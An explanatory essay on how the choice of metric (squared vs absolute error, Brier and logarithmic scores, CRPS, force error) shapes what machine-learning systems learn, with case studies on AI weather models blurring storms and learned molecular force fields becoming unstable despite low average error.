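# How the choice of metric shapes what machine-learning systems optimise and what counts as progress

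## What a metric does in machine learning

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a program's behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. A developer sets up a model, which is a calculation with many adjustable numbers (its parameters), and a training procedure changes those numbers until the model does well on the examples. A metric defines "doing well" in a form that a computer can calculate. It is a rule that turns a system's outputs into a number, which people use to train the system, choose between versions of it or report on it. Examples include the percentage of photographs that a model labels correctly and the average gap, in degrees, between forecast and measured temperatures.

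People rarely care about a metric for its own sake. A hospital buys diagnostic software because it wants patients to get the right treatment, but before buying, it can check how often the software agrees with doctors on old records. The outcome of interest is what users want from a system, whether or not anything measures it. A proxy is a metric that stands in for an outcome too hard to measure. How well a proxy serves depends in part on choices that seem minor, such as whether to square each error before averaging. Those choices influence what training produces and how quickly a field seems to advance, since people who read the results judge progress by the metric.

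### Training, choosing and reporting

The most direct use of a metric is as the training loss, the number that training lowers by adjusting a model's parameters. Training computes the loss on some examples, works out which small change to each parameter would lower it, makes those changes and repeats. This works only if the loss responds to small changes, and many natural metrics don't. Suppose a model puts the chance that a scan shows a tumour at 62%, and a tiny adjustment raises it to 63%. The model's answer is "tumour" either way, so accuracy, the share of correct answers, stays the same and gives no indication of how to adjust the parameters. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, point out that, for this sort of reason, practitioners rarely optimise accuracy directly. They train on smoother substitutes and often go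 back to accuracy, or something like it, to select the final model.

Selecting a model is a separate use of a metric. A team usually trains several versions of a model and needs a number to decide which one to keep. It then reports a number, typically a benchmark score, to customers, other researchers or the public. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks together with a metric for scoring them.

A different metric can be used at each stage of developing a modern language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by assigning a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The training loss is cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what came next. A model that gave the true next word a probability of 1 every time would score 0, and one that gave it 1/8 every time would score 2.08, using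 natural logarithms. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks, a reward scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward may come from a program that checks an answer or from an estimate of what human raters would like. The developer may then use scores on a private set of questions to choose which version to release, and announce it with a percentage on a public benchmark.

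One metric can also serve all of these purposes. A developer can train on cross-entropy, keep the version with the lowest cross-entropy on text held back from training, and publish that figure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes it as a common measure across companies. Pachocki is the chief scientist of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

A developer who uses a different metric for each job is relying on the metrics to improve together, and they often do. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) cites evidence that models with lower training loss on high-quality text tend to do better on later tasks. There can be exceptions, so the best model on one metric may not be the best on another.

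### The metric decides the best answer

Suppose there is a two-in-three chance of no rain tomorrow and a one-in-three chance of 10 mm. A forecaster who knows these odds still has to give one figure. Squared error squares each miss before averaging, while absolute error averages the sizes of the misses.

| Forecast | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 3.33 mm (the mean) | 22.2 | 4.44 |
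| 0 mm (the median) | 33.3 | 3.33 |

Lower is better in both columns, so the mean has the better score on squared error and the median has the better score on absolute error, even though the forecaster's knowledge is the same in both rows.

Moving the forecast slightly shows why. Raising it from 0 to 1 mm takes it 1 mm further from two of the outcomes and 1 mm closer to the third, so the average absolute error rises by a third of a millimetre. The same step lowers the average squared error, because it adds 1 to each of two terms but cuts the third from 100 to 81. Squared error keeps falling until the forecast reaches 3.33 mm, the mean of the three outcomes. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, states the general result that, whatever the forecaster's distribution of possible outcomes, its mean minimises the expected squared error and any median of it minimises the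 expected absolute error.

Which answer is better depends on what the forecast is for. Someone filling a reservoir over 300 such days should expect about 1,000 mm in total, so a daily forecast of 0 would be useless to them. Someone who wants the figure to be close on most days is better off with 0. A machine-learning system is trained to minimise whatever loss its developer chooses, perhaps because it is standard, regardless of how the forecast will be used. Squared error moves the model's forecast towards 3.33 mm, an amount of rain that never falls on any of these days. The same pull towards the average blurs some machine-made weather maps.

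### Scores for probabilities

One way to avoid reducing the uncertainty to a single figure is to ask for a probability. This requires a metric that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they believe. The usual example is the Brier score, from 1950. For a yes-or-no event, it is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

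A forecaster who believes that rain has a 70% chance does best under the Brier score by stating 70%. Her expected penalty is then 0.21, compared with 0.25 if she hedges at 50% and 0.30 if she exaggerates to 100%. If the penalty is the absolute difference instead of the square, her expected penalty is 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%, so she does best by claiming a certainty she doesn't have. This is the same effect as in the rainfall example, because with rain coded as 1 and no rain as 0, the mean of the outcomes is 0.7 and the median is 1.

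A scoring rule for probability forecasts is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give two strictly proper examples: the Brier score and the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Cross-entropy is the average of the logarithmic score, which is a large part of the reason to train on it, since a language model minimises its expected loss by matching its probabilities to the text. Scoring a forecast as right or wrong by which side of 50% it falls on is proper but not strictly proper, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, because all forecasts on the same side get the same score. Someone who believes an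 event has a 70% chance would therefore have the same expected score if they reported 51% or 99%.

Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data, so propriety alone does not settle which metric to use. Suppose ten events all happen. One forecaster gave each of them a 60% chance, and a second gave nine of them 99% and the tenth 0.1%. Lower is better on both the Brier and logarithmic scores. The second forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.10 against 0.16, but the first has the better logarithmic score, 0.51 against 0.70, because the logarithmic score penalises a single near-certain mistake so heavily.

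### What counts as large, small or nothing

The size of a difference depends on how the metric weighs one error against another, the shape of its scale, and what it leaves out.

The weight given to each error separated the two forecasters above. Squared error counts a miss of 10 a hundred times as much as a miss of 1, while absolute error counts it ten times as much. For yes-or-no decisions, accuracy counts a false alarm and a missed case equally. Flores and colleagues give the example of criminal sentencing, where optimising for accuracy means treating a wrongful imprisonment as no worse than a wrongful release. They also show that the Brier score and log loss (another name for cross-entropy) each amount to an average over many possible views of how bad one kind of mistake is relative to the other. The Brier score weights these views evenly, while log loss gives extra weight to the extremes,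 where one kind of mistake is far worse than the other.

The weights given to different mistakes can change which program is better. *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) opens with a factory manager choosing between two programs that sort components by durability. Program A makes one kind of mistake on 15% of components and the other kind on 23%, while program B makes them on 18% and 7%. B is right 75% of the time and A only 62%, and most of the common metrics favour B. But if correct decisions cost nothing and the first kind of mistake costs more than about five and a third times as much as the second, A costs the factory less. The manager reasonably asks how he can know that the metrics are appropriate, and the developers reply that they are widely used.

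Accuracy also weights each class by how common it is. If 95% of cases belong to one of two classes, a program that always names that class is 95% accurate but has learned nothing useful. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) analyses an alternative, macro recall, which takes the share of cases the program gets right in each class and averages those shares. The same program scores 50% on macro recall. A program that gets 90% of each class right scores 90% on both metrics, so it ranks below the first program on accuracy but well above it on macro recall.

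A metric's scale can change how progress looks without changing how models rank. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, which is also called log-perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone guessing the roll of a fair eight-sided die. If three successive models have cross-entropies of 3, 2 and 1, progress looks steady. The same results expressed as perplexities are 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, so the improvement falls from 12.7 in the first step to 4.7 in the second, and progress appears to be slowing.

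Any strictly increasing transformation likewise keeps the order of the models and changes the gaps between them. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) makes this point about taking logarithms of forecasters' scores. The order is guaranteed to stay the same only when the transformation is applied to the final score. Squared and absolute error could disagree about the rainfall forecasts because squaring, although an increasing transformation of the size of each miss, comes before the averaging.

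Percentages are bounded metrics, meaning they have a highest possible value, and a one-point gain removes a larger share of the remaining errors as scores approach that limit. Going from 50% to 51% correct removes one error in fifty, while going from 98% to 99% removes half of them. Which is the larger advance depends on the consequences of the errors. A similar choice of scale can make an ability seem to have appeared suddenly.

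Some differences do not affect a metric at all. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) sorts common metrics by the errors that affect them. Precision, the share of a program's positive calls that are correct, leaves out the cases it missed, while recall, the share of true cases that it finds, leaves out false alarms. Squared and absolute error do not distinguish a forecast that is too high from one that is equally far too low, a difference that matters when designing a flood barrier. Scores usually leave out speed and robustness. Opitz concludes more generally that no perfect metric can exist, since reducing a full table of a program's right and wrong answers to one number must lose information.

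### Which numbers researchers report

For a long time, most machine-learning researchers reported a single metric. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues, 2020) examined 3,867 papers listed on Papers with Code, a public repository of machine-learning results. The papers contained 32,209 results on 2,298 benchmark datasets. The repository showed only one metric for 77.2% of the datasets. Accuracy was the most common metric, used for 38% of the datasets, and it was the only metric for 83.1% of those. Volunteers copied the results into the repository, so some papers may have reported more metrics than the survey counted.

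Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was still the most common metric for yes-or-no classifiers at two of the three, with a share of over 50%. The shares for the Brier score and log loss were below 15% and 5%, respectively.

The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, a guide for benchmark designers by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, defends the single familiar number on practical grounds, arguing that researchers use a benchmark if they can understand the result at once. Accuracy has a clear floor and ceiling, whereas few readers could answer the guide's question, "what does a cross entropy loss of 1.8 mean?" (It means a perplexity of about 6, which is only slightly easier to interpret.) People may never adopt a benchmark with eight scores, in which case it improves nothing. I don't think this argument justifies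 using accuracy when some errors are much more harmful than others, but it does explain why scores with better properties have not readily replaced it.

### Goodhart's law

The best-known warning about metrics is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

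*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of decision-making agents, illustrates the mildest version of Goodhart's law with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height correlates imperfectly with ability, so the tallest candidates are not the best ones. A harsher version occurs when the search for high scores leads to cases unlike those in which the proxy worked. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric further stops helping the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between metric and goal. If the metric is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount, searching for the highest score will find those errors. The law is not universal. *The Strong, Weak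 and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) includes a case in which goal and proxy keep rising together however hard one optimises.

A metric can mislead even when nobody is optimising it, because someone reads the score and believes it. Gneiting showed this by simulating a volatile asset price over 100,000 days. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the prices and forecast the true mean each day, while an "optimist" always forecast 5 and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, at 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. The pessimist had the lowest absolute error, at 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97. The optimist had the lowest relative error, which divides each error by the forecast.

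The pessimist had repeated one number that happened to suit absolute error. The best forecast under that metric was the median, which here was less than half the mean that the statistician was reporting. A forecaster with her knowledge who had also known the metric in advance would have given the median and scored 0.86. Gneiting therefore recommends telling forecasters beforehand how they will be scored, or telling them which quantity to forecast and scoring them with a metric that fits it.

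## Weather forecasts trained on squared error

For decades, weather services have made their main forecasts by solving the equations of atmospheric motion on supercomputers. Many meteorologists regard the system at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) as the best of this kind. In the early 2020s, neural networks that learn from past weather began to match it with far less computing. Most of the early ones were trained on squared error, and their maps became smoother the further ahead they forecast, with storms that were too weak. This happened for the same reason that the forecast in the rainfall example was 3.33 mm. Expected squared error is lowest at the mean of the possible outcomes, even when the mean itself can't happen.

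### How a neural weather model learns

GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, is the most studied of these models. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that covers the globe with 1,038,240 grid points, about 28 km apart at the equator. Each point has 227 numbers, such as the temperature, wind and humidity at different heights. The model takes in the current weather and the weather six hours earlier, and predicts the weather six hours ahead. It then uses its prediction as the current weather and repeats the step, so a ten-day forecast takes forty steps.

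The training data were 39 years of ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past global weather. The training procedure compared each forecast with ERA5 at every grid point, squared the differences, and adjusted the model's parameters to lower their weighted average, the loss. At first the loss covered a single six-hour step. The researchers then gradually raised the number of steps to 12, so that the loss included errors over three days.

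Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast, on 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time (how far ahead the forecast is for). GraphCast had the lower root mean squared error (RMSE) on 90.3% of them. The exceptions were mostly in the stratosphere, where the training loss gave errors the least weight. Without the two highest levels, GraphCast was significantly better on 99.7% of the remaining combinations.

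Lam and colleagues also reported the side effect. Training over more steps improved the scores at longer lead times and made the forecasts blurrier.

### The double penalty

Suppose a storm of strength 10 will hit either cell A or cell B of the grid with equal probability, and nothing in the data indicates which.

| Forecast for A and B | Squared error if A is hit | Squared error if B is hit | Expected error |
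|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| 0 and 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 and 5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The first forecast is exactly right half of the time. The rest of the time it has an error of 100 for the storm it missed in B and another 100 for the storm it wrongly placed in A. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. On average, the first forecast therefore does no better than a forecast of no storm. A forecast of half-strength storms in both A and B scores best, although that will certainly not happen.

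*Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version. If a quantity varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, a forecast with standard deviation s and correlation r with the truth has an expected squared error of s² + 1 − 2rs. This error is lowest when s equals r. If the correlation is 0.5, the best forecast varies half as much as the real weather and has an error of 0.75. A forecast that varies as much as the real weather has an error of 1, the same as a forecast of zero every day.

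This calculation applies separately to weather features of each size. A weather map is a sum of waves of different lengths, much as a sound is a sum of frequencies, and the total squared error is the sum of the errors at each wavelength. Long waves, which span thousands of kilometres, stay predictable for days, but short waves, which carry the detail of fronts and storms, soon become unpredictable. A forecast can therefore lower its squared error by flattening the short waves, and by flattening more of them as the lead time grows.

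Subich and colleagues at Canada's environment ministry tracked waves about 400 km long in the forecasts of a coarser version of GraphCast as it trained. The model quickly learned to make these waves too weak, then strengthened them only as far as it learned to place them correctly.

### Smooth maps and weak storms

The blurring does not seem to depend on the network's design. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, ran ten AI weather models with very different designs from 30 starting dates. Every design trained on squared error lost power at short wavelengths, meaning that its forecasts varied less at small scales. Regional models behave similarly. *A comparison of stretched-grid and limited-area modelling for data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2025) found that training over several steps made every variable it examined vary less, so forecasts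 were less realistic at later lead times.

How much blurring matters depends on what the forecast is for. Winds on a scale of thousands of kilometres steer a tropical cyclone, so blurring hardly affects its predicted path. GraphCast's median track error was lower than HRES's. But a cyclone's strength depends on its much smaller core. Subich and colleagues found that GraphCast's five-day forecast for Hurricane Ian in 2022 put the storm within about 125 km of its true position but made it unrealistically weak. On average, GraphCast also underestimated the strength of that summer's tropical cyclones, and did so by more at longer lead times.

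Blurring also complicates the comparison with physics-based models, whose equations do not smooth their forecasts in this way. GraphCast might have had the lower RMSE just because its forecasts were smoother. Lam and colleagues tested this by applying to each model's forecasts the blurring filter that minimised their RMSE. GraphCast still had the lower RMSE on 88.0% of the combinations, down from 90.3%, so very little of its lead came from smoothness.

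### Changing the loss

One remedy is to keep a single forecast and remove the reward for flattening it. At any one wavelength, let a be the strength of the forecast waves, b the strength of the real ones and c the correlation between them. The squared error is then

(a − b)² + 2ab(1 − c).

The first term penalises waves of the wrong strength, and the second penalises waves in the wrong place. The second term shrinks as the forecast strength, *a*, decreases, so a model can lower its loss by weakening waves whose position it can't predict. Subich and colleagues replaced *ab* in the second term with the larger of *a*² and *b*², where *b* is the real strength. Making the forecast waves weaker than the real ones then increases the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so the loss is lowest when the two strengths match, however poor the correlation.

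The researchers trained the finished GraphCast further with the new loss. This took 26.2 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one AI chip running for a day), compared with about a GPU-year to train a similar model from scratch. The new version forecast cyclones about as strong as those in the HRES data it had trained on, and its position errors were no worse.

The headline improvement in "effective resolution", from 1,250 km to 160 km, compares two different faults. The original model's five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of the real power at wavelengths of 1,250 km. The new model has no comparable loss, but its longer forecasts contain too much variation at wavelengths below roughly 160 km, and some of that fine detail is noise.

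*FastNet* (2025) tested the modified loss again, in the model of the same name, and found that it gave much more realistic power at each wavelength, while RMSE was a few percent higher than with squared error. Subich and colleagues had suggested that wavelets, which are short, localised waves, might serve the same purpose in regional models. *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models* (2026) reports that a wavelet loss restored much of the missing power in surface variables at lead times of 6, 24 and 72 hours. Its effect on errors at individual points varied between variables.

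### A theorem from image restoration

Researchers who restore damaged photographs had already encountered this conflict between realism and squared error. Many sharp images could have produced the same blurry one. Qiu (2026) explains in *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* that the restoration with the lowest expected squared error is the average of those sharp images, which is itself blurry.

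Yochai Blau and Tomer Michaeli proved a general result about image restoration in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2018). Distortion is the expected error between a restored image and the original. They measure perceptual quality by the gap between the distribution of restored images and that of real ones, which is zero if the two are statistically indistinguishable. Let P(D) be the smallest gap that any method can achieve with a distortion of at most D. P(D) never increases as D increases, and it is convex if the measure of the gap is convex, as most standard ones are. If the method with the least distortion produces unrealistic images, any more realistic method must have more distortion.

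Allowing more distortion only adds to the methods available, so the smallest gap can't increase. To prove convexity, suppose we choose at random between two methods for each image. The mixture's distortion is the average of the two distortions, and its gap is at most the average of the two gaps.

Blau and Michaeli also showed that requiring perfect realism at most doubles the smallest possible expected squared error. The storm example reaches this limit. A forecaster who tosses a coin and predicts a full-strength storm in A or B produces maps with the same statistics as the real weather, but her expected error is 100 instead of 50. Moving part of the way toward realism adds little error at first, as convexity would suggest. If she predicts 6 in the cell she picks and 4 in the other, her expected error is 52, and with 8 and 2 it is 68.

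Realism has limited value in a single forecast. A forecaster who places the storm by coin toss always draws a map that looks like real weather, but half the time the storm is in the wrong place. Qiu similarly notes that plausible detail in a photograph may be detail the camera never recorded.

### Forecasting many possible outcomes

A forecaster can avoid that problem by issuing many realistic maps. Weather centres have done this for about three decades with ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. Each forecast, called a member, shows one possible future. If half the members have a storm in A, the ensemble gives A a 50% chance of one.

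To train a neural network to do this, developers need a loss that rewards the right amount of variety. Several have chosen the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole distribution of forecasts with a single outcome. For any threshold z, such as 20 °C, the forecast implies a probability F(z) that the outcome y will be no higher than z. Once the outcome is known, the right answer is 1 or 0. The CRPS squares the difference and adds up the results over all thresholds:

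CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome y is no higher than z and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is the Brier score summed over every threshold, and like the Brier score it is strictly proper. For an ensemble, it equals the average distance between the members and the outcome, minus half the average distance between one member and another. If all the members are identical, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error.

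In the storm example, suppose half the members of a large ensemble have the storm in A and half have it in B. In each cell, the members are on average 5 away from the outcome and 5 away from each other, so the score is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, or 5 for both cells together. Blurring no longer helps, because a single forecast of 5 in each cell has an expected score of 10, the same as a forecast of 10 in one cell and 0 in the other, or a forecast of no storm.

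Lang, Alexe and colleagues used this approach at ECMWF in *AIFS-CRPS* (2024). During training, their model makes two or four forecasts from the same starting weather, using different random numbers for each. The loss falls when the forecasts are close to the real weather, and also when they differ from each other. Under the usual correction to the CRPS for small ensembles, if all members but one match the outcome exactly, the last can take any value without penalty. Lang and colleagues prevented this by mixing in 5% of the uncorrected score.

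The ensemble members kept their fine detail throughout the forecast, while ECMWF's squared-error version of the same model lost more of it each day. For most variables above the surface, the ensemble's scores were 5–20% better than those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Its scores could be worse in the stratosphere, which Lang and colleagues attribute to how the loss weights different heights. The ensemble was also too spread out for some variables outside the tropics. Training the higher-resolution version took about seven days on 128 GPUs, even though it used only two members at a time to save money.

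GenCast, another Google DeepMind model, generates its members by diffusion, a method also used in image generators. It starts with random noise and removes it over repeated passes, leaving a plausible weather map for 12 hours later. The loss for each pass is still a squared error, but different starting noise produces different sharp maps instead of one average. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes GenCast as the first machine-learning model to clearly outperform ECMWF's ensemble. GenCast is slow because every step of every forecast needs many passes through the network.

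Alet and colleagues' own model, FGN, needs only one pass per step and trains on the CRPS of two forecasts at a time. The CRPS scores each location separately, so in the storm example, an ensemble in which half the members have storms in both cells and half have none would score the same as the correct ensemble, though neither outcome is possible. FGN's design discourages such errors. Each of its networks varies its forecasts only through 32 random numbers that affect the whole globe at once, so it can't easily vary one place independently of its neighbours.

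FGN had a lower CRPS than GenCast on 99.9% of targets, by an average of 6.5%. It produces a 15-day forecast in just under a minute on a single AI chip, eight times as fast as GenCast. But it is a larger model, with four networks trained separately for 490 chip-days each.

### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Blurring should harm forecasts of extremes most, and researchers have disagreed about what the evidence there means. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected cases from 2020, including 162,751 for heat, in which the weather at a grid point broke its 1979–2017 record for that month. HRES had lower errors than GraphCast and two other AI models on heat, cold and wind records at nearly all lead times, although most of the AI models were better on ordinary days. The AI models also fell further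 short when records were broken by larger margins. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models struggle to extrapolate beyond their training data.

The growing shortfall is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Suppose temperatures of 36, 38, 40, 42 and 44 °C are equally likely every day, and a forecaster who knows this always predicts the mean, 40. Her forecasts are unbiased overall, but if the record is 41, they are 2 degrees too low on days that break it by one degree and 4 degrees too low on days that break it by three. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Beyond the record* that any forecast of the mean, even a perfect one, will underestimate events selected for being extreme. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem and repeated the test on cases where the forecast, rather than the outcome, exceeded the record. HRES still did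 better.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object to comparing HRES with models trained on squared error. Such a model estimates the mean of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES simulates one of them. They point out that the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble also had much larger errors on heat records than HRES did, and that HRES forecast higher temperatures than that average in more than 80% of the record cases. Averaging therefore mutes extremes in a physics-based system too, so HRES's advantage on records does not show that it has more information about them.

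Comparing ensembles with ensembles reverses the result for heat. Wessel and colleagues tested Google's operational versions of FGN and GenCast on land temperatures in 2022. Three days ahead, FGN's Brier score for whether a heat record would be broken was 24% better than that of ECMWF's ensemble, and GenCast's was 21% better. Depending on lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9–17% for FGN and 11–21% for GenCast. A standard statistical correction brought ECMWF's figure down to 9–16%, but its Brier scores remained worse.

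Even the blurred forecasts contain useful information about extremes. A user who has learned that a forecast of 5 often precedes a storm of 10 can act on it. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) turned the forecasts of HRES, GraphCast and two other AI models into probabilities, using the best statistical fit for each. GraphCast and FuXi, another AI model, were then the most informative about extremes in most settings, including at record-breaking thresholds. The fit used the test data, so these scores show what a forecast could offer after correction and may be better than users would get in practice.

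The case for the AI ensembles is weaker for wind and depends on the scoring method. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four of them with ECMWF's ensemble, using a version of the CRPS that counts only thresholds beyond the old record. Two days ahead, all four were 18–34% better on heat, but a small version of GenCast was 29% worse on wind. About 99% of FGN's improvement on heat came from cases in which no record was broken, where it gave a lower probability of a record. When heat records were broken, its ordinary CRPS was 3.1% worse than ECMWF's. The results also depend on the reference data. When they re-examined the single forecasts for 2020, the AI models had lower errors than HRES on temperature records if ERA5 served as the truth, but higher errors if ECMWF's operational data did.

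### When the mean is the right forecast

Some users need a smooth forecast. Suppose a company owns a wind farm in each of the two cells and has to promise each farm's output a day ahead. A storm produces 10 units of power at whichever farm it hits, and the penalty for each farm is the square of the difference between promised and actual output. Promising 5 units from each farm costs 50 on average, and every other promise costs more. It doesn't matter to the company that the two half-strength storms will never occur. A harbour master in cell A deciding whether to close the port, however, needs to know that there is an even chance of a full-strength storm, and could easily leave the port open on a forecast of 5.

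An ensemble can serve both of them, because the average of its members estimates the mean. That average can be at least as accurate as the forecast of a model trained directly on squared error. Lang and colleagues found that the average of their CRPS-trained ensemble had a lower RMSE than the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for most variables above the surface. An ensemble takes more computing, since 50 members require 50 forecasts, at about four minutes each on one GPU for the higher-resolution model. A company that needs only the mean has little reason to run 50 forecasts instead of one.

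## Force error and stability in molecular simulation

GraphCast makes a ten-day forecast by using its own output as its next input forty times. A molecular simulation with a learned model repeats this loop hundreds of thousands of times, so errors can build up far more. But researchers have mostly trained and compared these models on their average error in a single step, and some of the models with the lowest error produce simulations that soon become unstable.

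### How a learned force field works

Molecular dynamics predicts how atoms move. A program calculates the force on each atom, uses Newton's laws to move all the atoms a tiny distance, and repeats. Each step covers about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. Researchers use the simulated motion to work out a material's properties, such as how quickly lithium ions travel through a battery.

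The standard way to get accurate forces is density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical treatment of the electrons, but it is slow. *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Dynamical Stability in Inorganic Semiconductor Nanocrystals* (Usman, Suleymanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that one DFT step for a crystal of 149 atoms takes about 20 seconds on eight GPUs. Simulating a nanosecond takes a million steps, or about 230 days at that rate. A learned force field is a model, usually a neural network, that predicts the forces from the positions of the atoms. NequIP, one of those tested in the paper, takes 18 milliseconds per step on one GPU, or five hours for the nanosecond.

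The training data are snapshots of atoms with their correct energies and forces, and training typically lowers the squared errors in both. Researchers then report the force error, the average absolute difference between predicted and correct forces on snapshots held back from training. Its usual unit is meV/Å (thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström). An ångström is roughly the width of an atom.

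Users of molecular simulations usually need accurate statistical properties rather than the exact path of each atom. For example, the radial distribution function shows how common each distance between atoms is compared with a random arrangement, and diffusivity measures how fast atoms or molecules spread out.

### How a simulation breaks down

Suppose a model's force error is 0.7 meV/Å on almost every atom but 1,000 meV/Å on one atom in a million. The rare failures add only 0.001 meV/Å to the average error. A test on 10,000 snapshots of 192 atoms would include about two of these failures. A simulation of the same atoms over 500,000 steps requires 96 million force predictions and would include about 96.

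A single wrong force can destabilise a simulation if it pushes an atom much too close to its neighbour. The training snapshots usually come from simulations with correct forces, which keep atoms apart, so they contain few such close pairs, and the model may not have learned to push them apart again. Its next errors are then likely to be larger and to disturb more atoms. Testing on held-out snapshots is unlikely to reveal this problem because they usually come from the same simulations as the training data and so rarely include the states that the model's own errors lead to.

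Fu, Wu and colleagues (2022) observed this kind of collapse in *Forces are not Enough*. Simulations could run normally for a long time before a few atoms moved into impossible positions. The model then predicted enormous forces, and the damage quickly spread through the whole system. Shorter time steps did not make GemNet-T, one of the failing models, more stable in water, which suggests that the fault lay in its predicted forces.

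A simulation can also go wrong without collapsing. *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials* (2026) proves that a model can have arbitrarily small average errors in energy and force and still produce an almost completely wrong distribution of simulated states. Training on energies and forces therefore doesn't rule out such failures, though the proof doesn't show how often they happen.

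A model can have small average errors on real snapshots and still produce a badly wrong simulation. At a fixed temperature *T*, the probability of a state with energy *E* is proportional to exp(−*E*/*kT*), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Suppose real atoms spend a millionth of their time in some group of states, and a model makes the energy of those states too low by 28*kT*. Averaged over real snapshots, the energy error is only 0.00003*kT*. The wrong forces at the edge of the group also add little to the average force error, because real atoms are so rarely there. But the mistake multiplies the odds of being in the group by e²⁸, or about 1.4 trillion, so a long enough simulation would spend nearly all its time in those states.

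### Nine models and four kinds of system

To find out how often force error misleads, Fu and colleagues trained nine models and ran simulations with each. They used four kinds of system: small organic molecules, liquid water, the small peptide alanine dipeptide, and LiPS, a solid that conducts lithium ions and is relevant to batteries.

"Forces are not Enough" defined stability separately for molecules and for bulk materials. A simulated molecule became unstable when any bond was more than 0.5 Å longer or shorter than its normal length. For the bulk materials, water and LiPS, the researchers calculated the radial distribution function over a picosecond and summed its absolute differences from the correct function over all distances. The simulation was unstable if the total exceeded 3.0 for water or 1.0 for LiPS. These limits were loose enough that realistic simulations would never cross them,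 and the simulations that did cross them never recovered. The researchers measured physical properties only on the stable part of each run.

Each model was tested on water in five simulations of 500 picoseconds. The correct forces came from a simple classical model of water instead of DFT, so generating plenty of data took little compute. The table gives results for four of the models after training on 10,000 structures. Diffusivity is in 10⁻⁹ m²/s, and its correct value is 2.3.

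| Model | Force error (meV/Å) | Stable time (ps, out of 500) | Error in oxygen–oxygen distances | Error in diffusivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GemNet-T | 0.7 | 25 | 0.22 | too short to measure |
| NequIP | 1.5 | 500 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| DeepPot-SE | 5.8 | 247 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| SphereNet | 16.1 | 500 | 0.89 | 2.23 |

GemNet-T had the lowest force error of the nine models, but its simulations lasted 25 picoseconds on average, and measuring diffusivity takes at least 100 picoseconds. NequIP had twice the force error but completed every run. DeepPot-SE had eight times GemNet-T's force error, but its simulations lasted ten times as long and came closest to the correct diffusivity.

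Stability alone is also not enough to show that a model is accurate. SphereNet had the highest force error of the nine models and completed every run, but its error in diffusivity was about as large as if the water molecules had not moved. Its error in oxygen–oxygen distances was also far higher than NequIP's, though well below the 3.0 threshold for instability.

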